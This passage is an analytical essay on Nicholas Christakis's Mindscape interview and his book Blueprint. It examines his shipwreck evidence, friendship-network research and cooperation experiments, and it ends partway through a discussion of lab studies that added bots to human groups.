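# Nicholas Christakis on Sean Carroll's Mindscape: social networks, human goodness and artificial agents

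## The conversation and its claim that evolution made people good

Nicholas Christakis is a physician and sociologist at Yale University, where he runs the Human Nature Lab, which studies social networks and the biology of social behaviour. Sean Carroll is a physicist who writes books for general readers and hosts Mindscape, a podcast of long interviews with scholars from many fields. Christakis was the guest on episode 49, *Nicholas Christakis on Humanity, Biology, and What Makes Us Good*, released on 3 June 2019 (Human Nature Lab, 2019).

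Christakis's book *Blueprint: The Evolutionary Origins of a Good Society*, published that March, was the occasion for the conversation. According to the summary on Human Nature Lab's *Blueprint* page, humans are "pre-wired to make a particular kind of society", one full of love, friendship, cooperation and learning. Christakis told Carroll that scholars and the public had spent too long on the ways evolution shaped people for violence, tribalism, selfishness and lying. He did not deny any of that, but he thought that natural selection had equally shaped people for good and that the evidence for this had received too little attention.

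Artificial intelligence comes up once, about 26 minutes in, while Christakis is listing his sources of evidence. He mentions experiments in which his laboratory replaced some of the human players with bots, which gave the researchers complete control over part of the group. Carroll does not follow this up, and neither man makes any forecast about AI.

### The social suite

The core of the book is what Christakis calls the social suite, a list of eight traits that he finds in all human societies:

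- individual identity, meaning the ability to signal who one is and to tell other people apart
- love, a lasting attachment to a sexual partner
- friendship, a lasting bond with someone who is neither kin nor mate
- social networks, the sets of relationships that people form
- cooperation, which means paying a cost so that someone else, or the group, benefits
- in-group bias, a preference for one's own group over others
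- mild hierarchy, some inequality of status without domination by one person
- teaching and learning

Christakis includes on his list only traits that people have to express with each other. Evolution may also have made people risk-averse or religious, but he leaves these out because a person could be either while alone. In the book's endnotes, which the Dutch publisher Uitgeverij Balans (2019) has put online, he also excludes, for the same reason, a sense of purpose, a capacity for art and music, and a desire to tell or hear stories. He wants to know why societies take the form they do, and a trait that does not affect how people deal with each other cannot help explain that.

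Christakis includes individual identity here because he thinks social life depends on it, though it seems to belong to one person at a time. Parents need to know which child is theirs to feed, and people who want to repay a kindness need to remember who did it. He cites the human face as evidence. People with long hands tend to have wide hands, but the width of a nose does not predict its height. Because facial features vary independently, many more distinguishable faces are possible.

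The boundary is slightly blurred, since a desire to tell stories, for instance, is of little use without a listener. Christakis told Carroll that the list was a first approximation, like describing matter in terms of protons, neutrons and electrons before getting to quarks. He treats empathy as one of the smaller components, discussing it in the book but not listing it separately.

### The argument from group life

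When Carroll asked for the short version of the book, Christakis gave an argument that needs hardly any data. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Living near other people has costs, because they can kill, mistreat or deceive you.
2. If those costs had outweighed the benefits over the course of human evolution, people would have evolved to be solitary.
3. People are social.
4. So the benefits of a connected life outweighed the costs, and people's good qualities must have outweighed their bad ones.

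The first half of step 4 does follow: group life benefited the ancestors who lived it, at least on average. The second half needs more support, because living in a group can benefit its members without much kindness among them. A weak member of a brutal group may still do better by staying than by facing predators and hunger alone, and selection will then favour staying.

The premises also leave open who benefits. A band whose members love, feed and teach one another, but live partly by raiding the next valley, satisfies every premise. Its members are good to each other but not to their neighbours. Darwin saw this problem. *Celebrating the 150th anniversary of the Descent of Man* (Gavrilets, Richerson and de Waal, 2021) quotes his passage on a tribe rich in loyal and courageous members who helped each other and put the good of the group before their own. Darwin's point was that such a tribe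 would defeat most others. Christakis knows the problem too. The endnotes cite a 2016 paper he co-authored on how social networks shape the formation of raiding parties.

Christakis's argument supports goodness within groups but leaves open how people treat outsiders. He more or less granted this on the podcast, where he called in-group bias innate and depressing and wondered why people could not love their own group and simply be indifferent to the rest. His book claims more. The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes, reviewing it for *Nature* (2019), understood Christakis to mean that people have a genetic predisposition to be good to one another even beyond their immediate group. The psychologist David Barash, whose review in The Wall Street Journal, *‘Blueprint’ Review* (2019), was otherwise warm, wished for more present-day signs of people overcoming their narrow tribalism. He was right to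 ask for them, because reasoning about the net benefits of company cannot supply that evidence.

Christakis's second argument is based on the narrow range of societies that exist. Societies can be plotted in a space with axes for how many friends each person can have, how likely a person is to cooperate with a stranger, and how unequally wealth is divided. He claims that every human society on record sits in one small region of that space. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with humans lived some 85 million years ago, independently developed much the same arrangements, which suggests to him that there are only a few workable ways for a mammal to live socially. This argument is better than the first because it relies on facts that could have turned out otherwise. Its weakness became clear when Carroll asked what the region looks like and Christakis replied that it depends on which axes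 one picks. The researcher also chooses the scale, which can make a cluster look tight or loose.

Even a trait found in every society might come more from shared circumstances than from genes. When Carroll asked about the genetic evidence, Christakis said his laboratory had found that genes partly shape how people choose friends, and that there was some evidence for love. He said there was surprisingly little so far for cooperation in humans, the trait most important to the case for a good society, though there was some in other animals.

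On this point, Fuentes quoted a line from the book saying that people's genes seem to be working to build a safer and calmer world. He found this unlikely, given how genomes function and how much violence and inequality there has been in history. He wanted Christakis to use the extended evolutionary synthesis, which gives development and the ways organisms alter their surroundings a larger role in evolution alongside the selection of genes. But he credited Christakis with showing in detail how teaching and deep social bonds changed the conditions under which human ancestors evolved. Ogbunu and Boykin (2019), in *Is There a Human Blueprint?*, liked the attention to what societies have in common and noted that Christakis attributes the differences between them to culture. They objected to claims that go beyond his evidence, such as the suggestion that city life may be making the species smarter,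 or that organised religions may have selected for brains disposed to believe them.

Christakis answers the charge that he gives genes too much credit in his endnotes, where he specifies that the blueprint is the social suite, "not our DNA per se", and that it includes the human capacity for culture. Yet he told Erich Prince of the magazine Merion West that the blueprint is "written in our genes". In the same answer he said that by a good society he did not necessarily mean one that is good by twenty-first-century standards, which makes his thesis easier to defend but much less encouraging.

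### Shipwrecks as experiments

As an experiment, Christakis would like to leave babies with no culture on an island and come back thirty or forty years later to see what society they had made. The idea is old, and it is called the forbidden experiment. Herodotus describes a pharaoh who gave two infants to a shepherd to find out what language they would speak. Christakis uses shipwrecks as a substitute, because they strand groups of people on islands against their will.

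Christakis told Carroll that about 9,000 ships wrecked on coasts between 1500 and 1900, and that 20 of the wrecks met his criteria of at least 19 survivors living there for at least two months. The endnotes give a lower total of just over 8,100 wrecks, which Christakis and his assistants reached by taking an online catalogue of more than 176,000 lost ships and removing those that had not struck shore or that fell outside the four centuries. In the endnotes, the minimum stay is 60 days, and at least one person had to live to describe it. About one wreck in 400 qualified, and none was in Asia. For each, Christakis read the survivors' accounts and the archaeological evidence, where there was any. He readily admits that the survivors were adults who brought a language, a culture and usually a chain of command with them. He compared his method to Galileo's telescope, which was crude but still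 let Galileo see a lot.

His favourite case is two ships, the Grafton and the Invercauld, that were wrecked within a few months of each other on the same island in the Auckland group, south of New Zealand. In the transcript, he dates the wrecks to about 1846, but they happened in 1864, so someone probably swapped two digits. Scadden's *Castaways*, an entry in New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, dates the Grafton's wreck to 3 January 1864 and the Invercauld's to 10 May.

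The Grafton was a small schooner from Sydney with five men aboard, all of whom survived. On the podcast, Christakis begins their story with the others rigging a rope to bring their sick captain ashore, at some risk to themselves. According to Afloat, the man who had fallen ill on the voyage was François Raynal, a Frenchman looking for tin. *Grafton wreck and Epigwaitt hut*, from New Zealand's Department of Conservation, describes how the men put up tents made from sails, then built a hut from ship's timber and local trees, and then a forge to work metal. They taught one another their languages, held mathematics lessons, and taught one of the crew to read and write. Yacht's *Shipwreck of two crews with different outcomes* recounts that they also agreed they could dismiss their leader if he abused his position. In July 1865 three of them sailed an enlarged ship's boat to Stewart Island in five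 days and sent help back for the other two, whereas Christakis says all five sailed away.

ExplorersWeb's *Two Groups of Castaways Marooned on the Same Island* estimates that the Invercauld was wrecked about 40 kilometres to the north. Nineteen of its crew of 25 got ashore, and three survived. In Christakis's telling, the ship broke to pieces within an hour, and the men had some matches, a pencil and a few pounds each of ship's biscuit and salt pork. Eighteen of them climbed the cliffs to look for wild pigs and left an injured man at the bottom to die. They went on abandoning their weakest members, and there was cannibalism. According to the endnotes, class divisions were to blame for the disaster. The resourceful man in the party was a common seaman named Holding, and even after he had saved the captain and the mate, the captain seemed pleased to see him sent back to his proper station.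 A passing Portuguese ship picked up the three survivors a year after the wreck. The two crews never met, though the Grafton's captain once saw smoke in the distance. An appendix to his book, in NZETC's online collection, attributes the smoke to the Invercauld's camp.

The two stories are wonderful, but the comparison is flawed because the Grafton does not belong in the sample. Christakis told Carroll that he had relaxed his standards to include its crew of five. He did not do the same for the Jamaica Sloop of 1711, whose sixteen survivors camped for four months and which the endnotes list as an intriguing case left out. Because he waived a rule to include the case that best illustrates his thesis, that case should not count as a test of it.

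The crews differed in more than their willingness to help each other. The Grafton's men could strip timber and sails from the hull on the beach, while the Invercauld's had almost nothing. The Grafton's men also landed in midsummer, four months before the cold, whereas the Invercauld's landed in May, with winter coming on. And the Grafton had only five men to feed, compared with the Invercauld's nineteen. Any of these differences might explain a large part of the gap in survival, but two ships are too few to tell how much.

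Other wrecks in the same waters give Christakis some support, since castaways did not as a rule turn on each other and perish. Scadden lists nine wrecks that left castaways between 1864 and 1908, and the Invercauld stands out as the worst. Fifteen people reached the shore from the General Grant, wrecked in 1866, and ten were still alive when rescue came after 18 months. The Anjou in 1905 and the President Félix Fauré in 1908 each had a crew of 22 and lost nobody. But those two crews waited only two or three months, and the government had been leaving depots of food, tools and warm clothing in the islands since 1867. Supplies and a quick rescue seem to explain much of the survival.

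Christakis told Carroll about castaways who tied a message to the leg of a large seabird. The endnotes identify them as the thirteen men of the Tamaris, wrecked on the Crozet Islands in 1887. Someone found the note seven months later in Western Australia, more than four thousand miles away, but the men were never found. How they treated each other is unknown, as it is for every camp where everyone died. If cooperation helps people survive, as Christakis believes, then the surviving records over-represent cooperative groups, and his sample will make castaways look nicer than they were. His notes also cite a study of eighteen maritime disasters involving some fifteen thousand people, which concluded, however, that "every man for himself" best described their behaviour. The study does not refute him, because it concerns the hours of a sinking rather than months in a camp, but its sample is larger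 than his.

Christakis's boldest claim from the shipwrecks is that people often turn to friendship before they secure food and shelter, the reverse of the usual assumption. The book, as The Wall Street Journal quotes it, says that the successful crews met their material needs "precisely because they first attended to" friendship, cooperation and learning. When Carroll asked for evidence, Christakis pointed to the human capacity for culture, which lets people pass on knowledge and so live anywhere from the equator to the Arctic. That is a good reason to think that learning from others helps people feed themselves in the long run. But it does not show which came first on the Auckland Islands, where the men who had evenings free for mathematics also had a hut and enough to eat.

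### Early accidents and the innate pattern

Carroll raised a further difficulty. One crew started by saving a life and the other by abandoning one, and everything afterwards seemed to follow from that. Perhaps, he suggested, early chance events determine what kind of society a group becomes, and the social suite has little effect.

Christakis replied with an analogy to the human body. A child who goes hungry grows up short, and some South American peoples used to bind infants' heads into a long shape, but neither shows how bodies develop when left to themselves. In the same way, he said, scarcity or bad leadership can make a society depart from the innate pattern that people would otherwise follow.

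The analogy works for bodies because doctors have independent evidence of normal growth from measuring enormous numbers of well-fed children. There is no such baseline for societies, so the reply can fit any outcome. If a crew that cooperates shows the innate pattern, and a crew that falls apart shows only that something got in the way, no wreck could count against the theory. *Social behavior in the “Age of Empathy”?* (2013) makes a related criticism of research on empathy in general, where helpfulness has become the norm and aggression a deviation that needs explaining. One could equally ask what unusual circumstances made the Grafton's crew so decent.

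The Grafton's men were also cold and often short of food, yet Christakis holds them up as an example of human nature at work. He therefore can't discount the Invercauld because of hardship unless he says how much hardship is too much. Someone could work this out by scoring all 20 wrecks for salvage, climate and leadership, without knowing how each story ended, and then checking whether the well-supplied and well-led groups cooperated as the theory predicts. Until then, the wrecks show that strangers under great strain can build a cooperative society, but not how strongly they are inclined to do so.

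### Good roots

Near the end, Carroll turned to morality, where he expected to disagree with Christakis. Christakis began by complaining that moral philosophers have been trying to derive morality from axioms, as Euclid derived geometry, but have not found the axioms. He said that neither votes nor power can settle what is right, and mentioned the killing of autistic children in Nazi Germany as plainly wrong whatever people there thought of it.

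Christakis borrowed his answer from Philippa Foot, a British philosopher who remarked that in moral philosophy it helps to think about plants. A plant's roots are good if they let it live as a plant, just as a clock is good if it tells the time, and neither judgment depends on anyone's opinion. Christakis argues that because people have to live together, the traits that equip them to do so, such as love and friendship, are good in Foot's sense. He thinks it is no coincidence that these traits are also good in the everyday sense, since most of the virtues people praise are about how one treats others rather than oneself.

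Foot's sense of "good" applies too easily, since even a tapeworm can have excellent hooks. The social suite also contains a counterexample, in-group bias. Christakis believes this bias evolved to support cooperation, so it should be good by the standard of what equips people to live together. Yet he calls it awful, so he must be judging it by some other standard, which the suite's evolutionary roots do not supply.

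Carroll objected more generally that biology cannot justify morals, though he said it will have a huge influence on which ones people adopt. He separated morality, the question of what to do, from meta-ethics, the question of what justifies any answer. In his view, someone who chooses to live by very different values is not making the kind of mistake people make when they get the science or the logic wrong. Carroll calls himself a constructivist. He thinks people share enough concerns and desires to work out together how to live, and that they should relax about the lack of an absolute foundation.

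Christakis said, "I would sign up for that," but suggested that biology might supply the general rule, such as not killing strangers, while culture decides who counts as a stranger. Carroll answered that both of these are still morality, and that the meta-ethical question is why killing strangers is bad at all. Christakis accepted this and suggested instead that people evolved the capacity to argue about right and wrong, which gives them an outlet short of violence and binds them together even when they reach different conclusions. This idea fits Carroll's constructivism rather well, since that view depends on people being able to argue about morality without violence.

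By the end they agreed that moral feelings such as the sense of reciprocity are older than religion, and that only humans worry about the basis for their actions. Christakis still thought Carroll could be more charitable to the idea of a partly biological foundation. Carroll conceded most professional philosophers were against him and said it was just a matter of time.

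## How friendship networks support cooperation and learning

Christakis has much better evidence about friendship than about castaways, because he and others have mapped the friendships of many thousands of living people and run experiments with volunteers. He believes that friendship networks have a characteristic shape, and that natural selection favoured this shape because it helps people cooperate, learn from each other and avoid disease.

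### The shape of a friendship network

Two measures describe the shape of a friendship network. Transitivity is the extent to which a person's friends are friends with each other, from 0 if none are to 1 if all are. Degree assortativity is the tendency of people with many friends to be friends with others who have many. It is the correlation, across all friendships, between the number of friends each of the two people has, so it runs from −1 to 1.

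Two friendship networks can be very different even if each person has the same number of friends in both. For example, in a group of eight people, four might have three friends each and the other four only one. The four popular people could form a clique, in which they are all friends with each other, while the other four pair off. Or the popular people could form a ring, in which each is friends with two of the other popular people and one of the unpopular ones.

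| | Clique | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity among the popular | 1 | 0 |
| Degree assortativity | 1 | −0.33 |
| People an infection can reach from a random start, on average | 3 | 8 |

Christakis told Carroll that human networks tend to be assortative, with popular people befriending other popular people, while airline networks tend to be disassortative. Small airports connect to hubs but not to each other, so a traveller from Lebanon, New Hampshire, to New Haven, Connecticut, has to change planes in a hub such as Boston. An infection that starts in any city can reach Denver on the next flight and the whole country the day after. In an assortative network, he argued, an infection that starts among unpopular people tends to stay among them.

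My toy example exaggerates the effect because its network is in separate pieces, while real networks are mostly connected. Popular people also have more contacts who could infect them, and once one of them is infected, the disease should spread quickly to other popular people. Assortativity may therefore contain many small outbreaks but do little to limit those that reach the centre. The benefit also goes to the whole population, not especially to the people whose choice of friends produces it, so Christakis's explanation requires selection to act on groups as well as individuals, which he acknowledged is contentious.

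Christakis claims that people form one particular kind of friendship network out of all those possible, that they do so everywhere, and that elephants and dolphins form similar networks. For the second claim, he has network maps from the United States, Uganda, India, Honduras and Sudan. *Social networks and cooperation in hunter-gatherers* (Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues, 2012) reports transitivity and degree assortativity among the Hadza of Tanzania, which is better evidence for that claim than the same findings from another town or farming village would be.

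Carroll asked whether some simple process of making ties might produce such networks anyway, which would make their usefulness accidental. Christakis agreed this was possible. Ilany and Akçay (2016), in *Social inheritance can explain the structure of animal social networks*, had already given the idea some mathematical support, at least for transitivity. In their model, a newborn bonds with its mother and then may bond with others, usually with a higher probability for her companions than for anyone else. These rules were enough to reproduce the number of ties and the clustering in real networks of hyenas, hyraxes, dolphins and lizards. They also cite field evidence that young female elephants take on their mothers' bonds. If social inheritance does explain these networks, they may be similar across species only because the young stay close to their mothers.

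### Genes and popularity

The main genetic evidence comes from a study of twins in American schools, *Model of Genetic Variation in Human Social Networks* (Fowler, Dawes and Christakis, 2008), which compared 307 pairs of identical twins with 248 same-sex pairs of fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary. If both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, doubling the difference between their correlations gives the share of variation due to genes. For the number of classmates who named a person as a friend, the fitted model implies correlations of about 0.67 for identical twins and 0.44 for fraternal twins, so the estimated genetic share is 46%.

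Genes explained an estimated 47% of the variation in transitivity and 29% of the variation in centrality, which is how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. The ranges around these estimates are wide, running from 13% to 65% for transitivity. Genes seem to affect how much other people like you more than how many people you like. The researchers could not rule out that genes have no effect on the number of friends a person names.

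Identical twins may spend more time together than fraternal twins and so make the same friends, which would inflate the heritability estimates. Fowler and colleagues reply that studies of twins reared apart support the method, but those studies concern other traits, and time spent together affects friendship more than most traits. Ilany and Akçay suggest that some of the apparent heritability may come from copying parents' ties. This seems a weaker objection to a twin study, since fraternal twins also share parents.

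The bigger limitation is that heritability only measures genes' contribution to differences between people. If everyone had the same inborn urge to make friends, its heritability would be zero. The twin study is therefore evidence that genes influence who becomes popular, but it can't show why the species forms networks of the same shape. The study's simulation also gives Carroll some support. Fowler and colleagues gave each simulated student a fixed chance of attracting friends and a fixed inclination to introduce friends to each other, and these two traits were enough to produce a transitive and mildly assortative network. Making introductions may have been favoured by selection for some other reason, with the shape of the network as a by-product.

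### Why fewer neighbours can mean more cooperation

The structure may be useful whatever its origin. Cooperation is hard to sustain when everyone deals with everyone, because free-riders can collect the benefits wherever they go without contributing. Christakis told Carroll that in-group bias and friendship both ease this problem by reducing the number of people with whom one has to cooperate. In-group bias limits cooperation to members of a group, while friendship gives each person their own small circle.

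In-group bias is easy to trigger. Christakis described experiments in which researchers give three-year-olds blue or green T-shirts at random. The children understand that the colours are random, but still think children wearing the other colour should get no toys. Friendship is the more attractive of the two mechanisms because it reduces the scale of cooperation without creating an enemy. Christakis suggested weakening the bias by defining the group more broadly, such as a whole nation, or by judging people as individuals, which is possible because we can tell them apart.

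Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, worked out how few neighbours is few enough. Their rule is that natural selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k

where b is the benefit that a cooperator gives each neighbour, c is the cost of giving it, and k is the average number of neighbours. In the model, people hold fixed places in a network and either help all their neighbours or none. Now and then someone dies at random, and the neighbours compete to fill the gap with their own type, with better odds for those who have done well.

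Each type spreads to adjacent places, so cooperators end up near other cooperators. When a cooperator and a free-rider compete for the same gap, the calculation shows that the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the free-rider. That extra neighbour is worth b, but the cooperator gives up c for each of its k neighbours, so its net advantage is b − ck. If a favour takes 1 from the giver and is worth 4 to the receiver, a cooperator with three neighbours is ahead by 4 − 3 = 1, and cooperation can spread. With five neighbours, the cooperator is behind by 1, and cooperation dies out.

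The rule assumes a large population and a game that has only a small effect on survival. It also depends on how behaviour spreads. If people occasionally reconsider and either keep their own strategy or imitate a successful neighbour, the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed k + 2. If successful individuals reproduce first and their offspring replace a random neighbour, cooperation never wins.

Christakis and colleagues tested the rule with human players in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand et al., 2014). They placed players in a ring with the same number of neighbours on each side, and in every round each player chose whether to pay to help all their neighbours. In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high when the neighbours stayed the same and declined when the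 researchers reshuffled everyone each round.

The second experiment had 1,163 online players and tested nine combinations of neighbours (two, four or six) and ratio (2, 4 or 6). Over 15 rounds, cooperation kept falling in six combinations but levelled off in the three where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. Cooperators formed clusters only in those three, and free-riders there no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

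This is good evidence that stable neighbours help, but it doesn't establish the exact threshold. In two of the three successful combinations (a ratio of 4 with two neighbours, and 6 with four), the ratio only equals k + 2, the limit for players who imitate each other. Earlier experiments had found no benefit from networks. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) arranged groups of 24 people in five different networks and found that the arrangement made no significant difference to how much people gave. Rand and colleagues point out that the ratio in that study was about 2.67 with five neighbours, so the rule predicted failure. Two other earlier experiments met the condition but still found no benefit, which Rand and colleagues attribute to a lack of repeat sessions in one and players not knowing the payoffs in the other. These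 explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the results were known.

The mathematical model also leaves out the ability to remember who helped, which Christakis considers essential. Its cooperators help all their neighbours regardless. People can recognise a face and so return or refuse a favour, which Christakis thinks is why the ability was worth the brain power it requires. Friends go further and help each other without keeping a strict count of favours. Christakis gives the example of lowering a branch to someone who is drowning, which takes the helper little effort and saves the other person's life.

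### Learning from people who know more

Friends and neighbours share knowledge, which is easy to give because the giver still has it afterwards. Christakis told Carroll that a good high-school student today knows enough mathematics to have been the best mathematician on the planet 500 years ago. No student could work all that out alone, but earlier generations discovered it and passed it on, along with roads, metalworking, farming and navigation. He credits this accumulated culture for people's ability to live almost anywhere, even at sea, where some peoples spend their whole lives and hunt for food under water.

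Social learning also gives people a reason to accept some inequality. Christakis distinguishes dominance, which rests on the harm an individual can do to others, from prestige, which rests on the benefits an individual can provide. Subordinates avoid a dominant animal with large antlers, but students seek out a prestigious teacher. Physical strength therefore matters less, and knowledge more, in a species whose members learn from each other.

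Christakis thinks this helps explain why human hierarchy is mild. He says there would be constant fighting without any hierarchy, and cites experiments in which Jessica Flack and others removed the top-ranking animals from groups of primates and saw fights break out even among the lowest-ranking. When there was too much hierarchy, he says, subordinates probably banded together and killed the tyrant, though he more or less admits that this is a guess about prehistory. The distinction between dominance and prestige is more useful, because it predicts that learners will gather around people who know things.

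### Whether behaviour spreads along ties

All this depends on people picking up behaviour from those around them. Christakis and the political scientist James Fowler became well known for reporting that obesity, smoking and happiness spread through social networks. But they observed people who had chosen their own friends, and friends may be alike for reasons other than influence.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. Their injuries then cause both to gain weight. An observer who doesn't know about the injuries might conclude that one student's weight gain caused the other's. Friends also share surroundings, so a new fast-food restaurant could lead both to gain weight.

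In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed that this problem is general. Without strong assumptions, researchers can't use data on friendships and behaviour to separate friends' influence from people's tendency to choose similar friends. One popular remedy was to look at one-sided friendships, where Ann names Bob as a friend but Bob doesn't name Ann. The reasoning was that if Bob's behaviour predicts Ann's better than hers predicts his, Bob is presumably influencing Ann. Shalizi and Thomas showed that this asymmetry can arise without any influence. Obesity may still spread between friends, but studies of this design can't establish that it does.

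Random assignment solves the problem because it prevents people from choosing similar partners. In *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks* (2010), Fowler and Christakis reanalysed public goods games whose organisers had randomly assigned strangers to new groups each round. Players who met generous partners gave more to the next group, whose members in turn gave more to others. The effect reached three steps from the original giver, and each extra contribution in the first round led to about three times as much over the whole game.

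Real friends, however, can drop each other. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013), Jordan, Rand and colleagues found that players who could change partners responded less to how their neighbours behaved, though selfishness remained contagious. The researchers suspect that these players cooperate to attract new partners, regardless of what their current partners do.

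The best evidence from ordinary life is a trial in the western highlands of Honduras. *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports the trial, which enrolled 24,702 people in 176 villages. Health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy, newborn care and childhood illness. The researchers randomly varied the share of households visited, from none to all in eight steps, and the method of selecting them. In some villages they chose households at random, and in others they chose random households and visited a friend of each one instead.

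The second method works because people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. In the ring of eight people described earlier, the average person has two friends, but a randomly chosen friend of a randomly chosen person has about 2.7. In the clique there is no gain, because everyone has the same number of friends. Visiting people's friends also spreads the teaching around a village. Picking the most popular people directly would tend to select a cluster who already know each other, because popular people are more likely to befriend other popular people (degree assortativity).

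Of 117 measures of knowledge, attitudes and practices, 33 improved significantly in the households that got the visits, and 18 showed significant effects on people who were not visited. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six. The effects reached friends of friends, knowledge spread more easily than practices, and choosing friends for the visits reduced the number of households needed to reach a given level of uptake. Because the researchers decided who got the teaching, the trial answers Shalizi and Thomas's objection for those outcomes. But the other 99 measures showed no significant spillover, and all 117 concerned health. The trial strongly supports Christakis's view of people as teachers and learners, but his evidence that kindness spreads still comes mainly from games.

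Popular people's ability to spread habits also has limits. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, combined simulations with data from an earlier trial of 5,773 people in 32 Honduran villages. They found that introducing a habit through the best-connected people works less well the more a village's ties are concentrated on them, especially if people adopt the habit only after seeing several others do so. In such villages, the other residents have few ties among themselves, so they hear of a new habit from only one source. On the podcast, Christakis had credited popular people with helping good things to spread. They now seem to do this best when their followers are also friends with each other.

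## What happened when bots were added to human groups

When Christakis mentioned bots on the podcast, he was referring to experiments in which his laboratory controls some of a group's members as well as the ties between them. He told Carroll that pupils learn physics from simple experiments, such as sliding a weight down a slope, and that social science had nothing comparable. His laboratory therefore wrote Breadboard, software named after the board on which students build electrical circuits from interchangeable parts.

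Breadboard is software that lets a researcher set who is connected to whom, how much money each person starts with, what each choice pays and how reliable the players' information is. Players join through a web browser, usually from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short paid tasks, and the software assigns them random places in a network.

Bots give researchers a further kind of control. A bot follows its rules exactly, so any difference in behavior between groups with different bots must come from the rules or from chance. Christakis uses the term "hybrid system" for a group in which people and machines interact socially.

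### Mistakes that help a group coordinate

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, studied people who all want the same thing but get in each other's way. They recruited 4,000 people for 230 networks of 20 places each. Every player picked green, orange or purple and could switch at any time. The group succeeded once no two neighbours had the same colour, but players could see only their own colour and their neighbours'. Each player was paid $2 for turning up and a bonus of up to $3, which shrank to nothing over five minutes.

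Nobody in this game gains by letting the others down, but a group can still get stuck. Suppose four people stand in a line and have two colours to choose from:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group is stuck | green | orange | orange | green |
| Ben switches at random | green | green | orange | green |
| Ann responds | orange | green | orange | green |

At first Ben and Cara clash. If Ben switches, he will clash with Ann instead, and if Cara switches, she will clash with Dan, so neither has a reason to switch. If Ben switches anyway, Ann clashes with her only neighbour and can solve the puzzle by turning orange. In larger networks, a useful mistake may create extra clashes before it removes any.

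In most of the groups, three bots took the places of three people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot took the colour least common among its neighbours, but some bots picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put the bots in the places with the most ties, the places with the fewest, or random places. The three levels of randomness and three kinds of placement made nine combinations. The researchers ran 20 groups for each and compared them with 30 groups of only humans.

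The bots clearly helped only when they had 10% randomness and the most ties. Of the 20 groups with these bots, 17 solved the puzzle, compared with 20 of the 30 groups without bots, and the median time fell from 232 seconds to 103. These bots did about as well as three fixed players whose colours the researchers had taken from a known solution, although they had information only about their own neighbours. The bots helped most in networks with few possible solutions.

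A bot with 10% randomness makes a random pick about every 15 seconds, which gives its neighbours time to adjust. Bots in the same central places that never picked at random reduced the number of clashes, but the deadlocks that no single player could fix lasted longer. The bots' neighbours also became less likely to try an odd colour. Bots with 30% randomness made a random pick about every five seconds, which broke up deadlocks but caused new clashes across the network. Position matters because a bot with many ties changes the situation for many people at once. The 10% bots even shortened deadlocks between people who had no tie to a bot. The more random the bots were, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours.

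One success out of nine calls for some caution. If the nine comparisons were independent and no bot had any effect, a result this strong would still turn up in at least one of them about one time in eight. However, an overall test also found differences among the conditions. The researchers then ran 20 more groups with 340 new people, told them which players were bots, and got similar solution times. The effect is probably real, but narrower than Christakis (2019) made it sound in his Atlantic essay, *How AI Will Rewire Us*. He wrote that groups with mistake-prone bots "consistently outperformed" groups whose bots made no mistakes. In the experiment, that depended on both the error rate and the bots' position.

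### Selfish bots and matchmaking bots

Cooperation is harder than coordination because each person is tempted to let others pay. Researchers study it with the public goods game, in which players choose between keeping money and giving it up for a larger benefit to others. In the laboratory's version, a player who contributes pays 5 cents for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives 10 cents. Players have to treat all their neighbours alike. Someone with four neighbours therefore faces these payoffs in each round:

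| Neighbours who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping the money |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| 3 | 10 cents | 30 cents |
| 2 | 0 | 20 cents |
| 1 | −10 cents | 10 cents |
| 0 | −20 cents | 0 |

A player earns 20 cents more by keeping the money than by contributing, whatever the neighbours do. But each player earns 20 cents if everyone contributes and nothing if nobody does.

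The table also shows why a few selfish bots could do a lot of damage. A contributor gains nothing from the game if two of their four neighbours are free-riding bots. If that person stops contributing, each of their neighbours, including those with no tie to a bot, loses 10 cents a round, and some of them may stop too.

Christakis reported this result in his 2019 essay. Several thousand people played a game in which the researchers doubled donations to neighbours, and about two-thirds of them were generous early on. After the researchers added a few free-riding bots that posed as people, the human players eventually stopped cooperating altogether, and Christakis wrote that the bots had turned generous people into "selfish jerks".

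No published paper seems to report this result. *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* (Christakis, 2023), an article in The Economist, retells the story and gives the size of the experiment as 1,024 people in 64 groups. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) gives the same numbers, but none of its 64 groups had free-riding bots. Most of its bots always contributed, and the rest played tit-for-tat, contributing at first and then copying the human neighbour's last choice.

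So the claim about selfish bots rests on his two essays, neither of which gives results for comparable groups without bots. That comparison matters because cooperation usually declines even without bots. In the 2020 paper, the share of people contributing in human-only groups fell from 65.1% to 36.4% over 30 rounds. The rule that the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed the number of neighbours also predicts a decline, since the benefit was only twice the cost and players had more than four neighbours on average. Free-riding bots may well speed up the decline, but the essays do not show by how much.

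The 2020 paper tested whether bots could stop the decline. Each group had 16 people, who started with $1 each and could recognise one another by permanent made-up names. After each round, the software picked 5% of the pairs at random and let one member of each pair form a tie with the other, or cut their tie if they already had one. In most conditions every person also had one bot as a neighbour.

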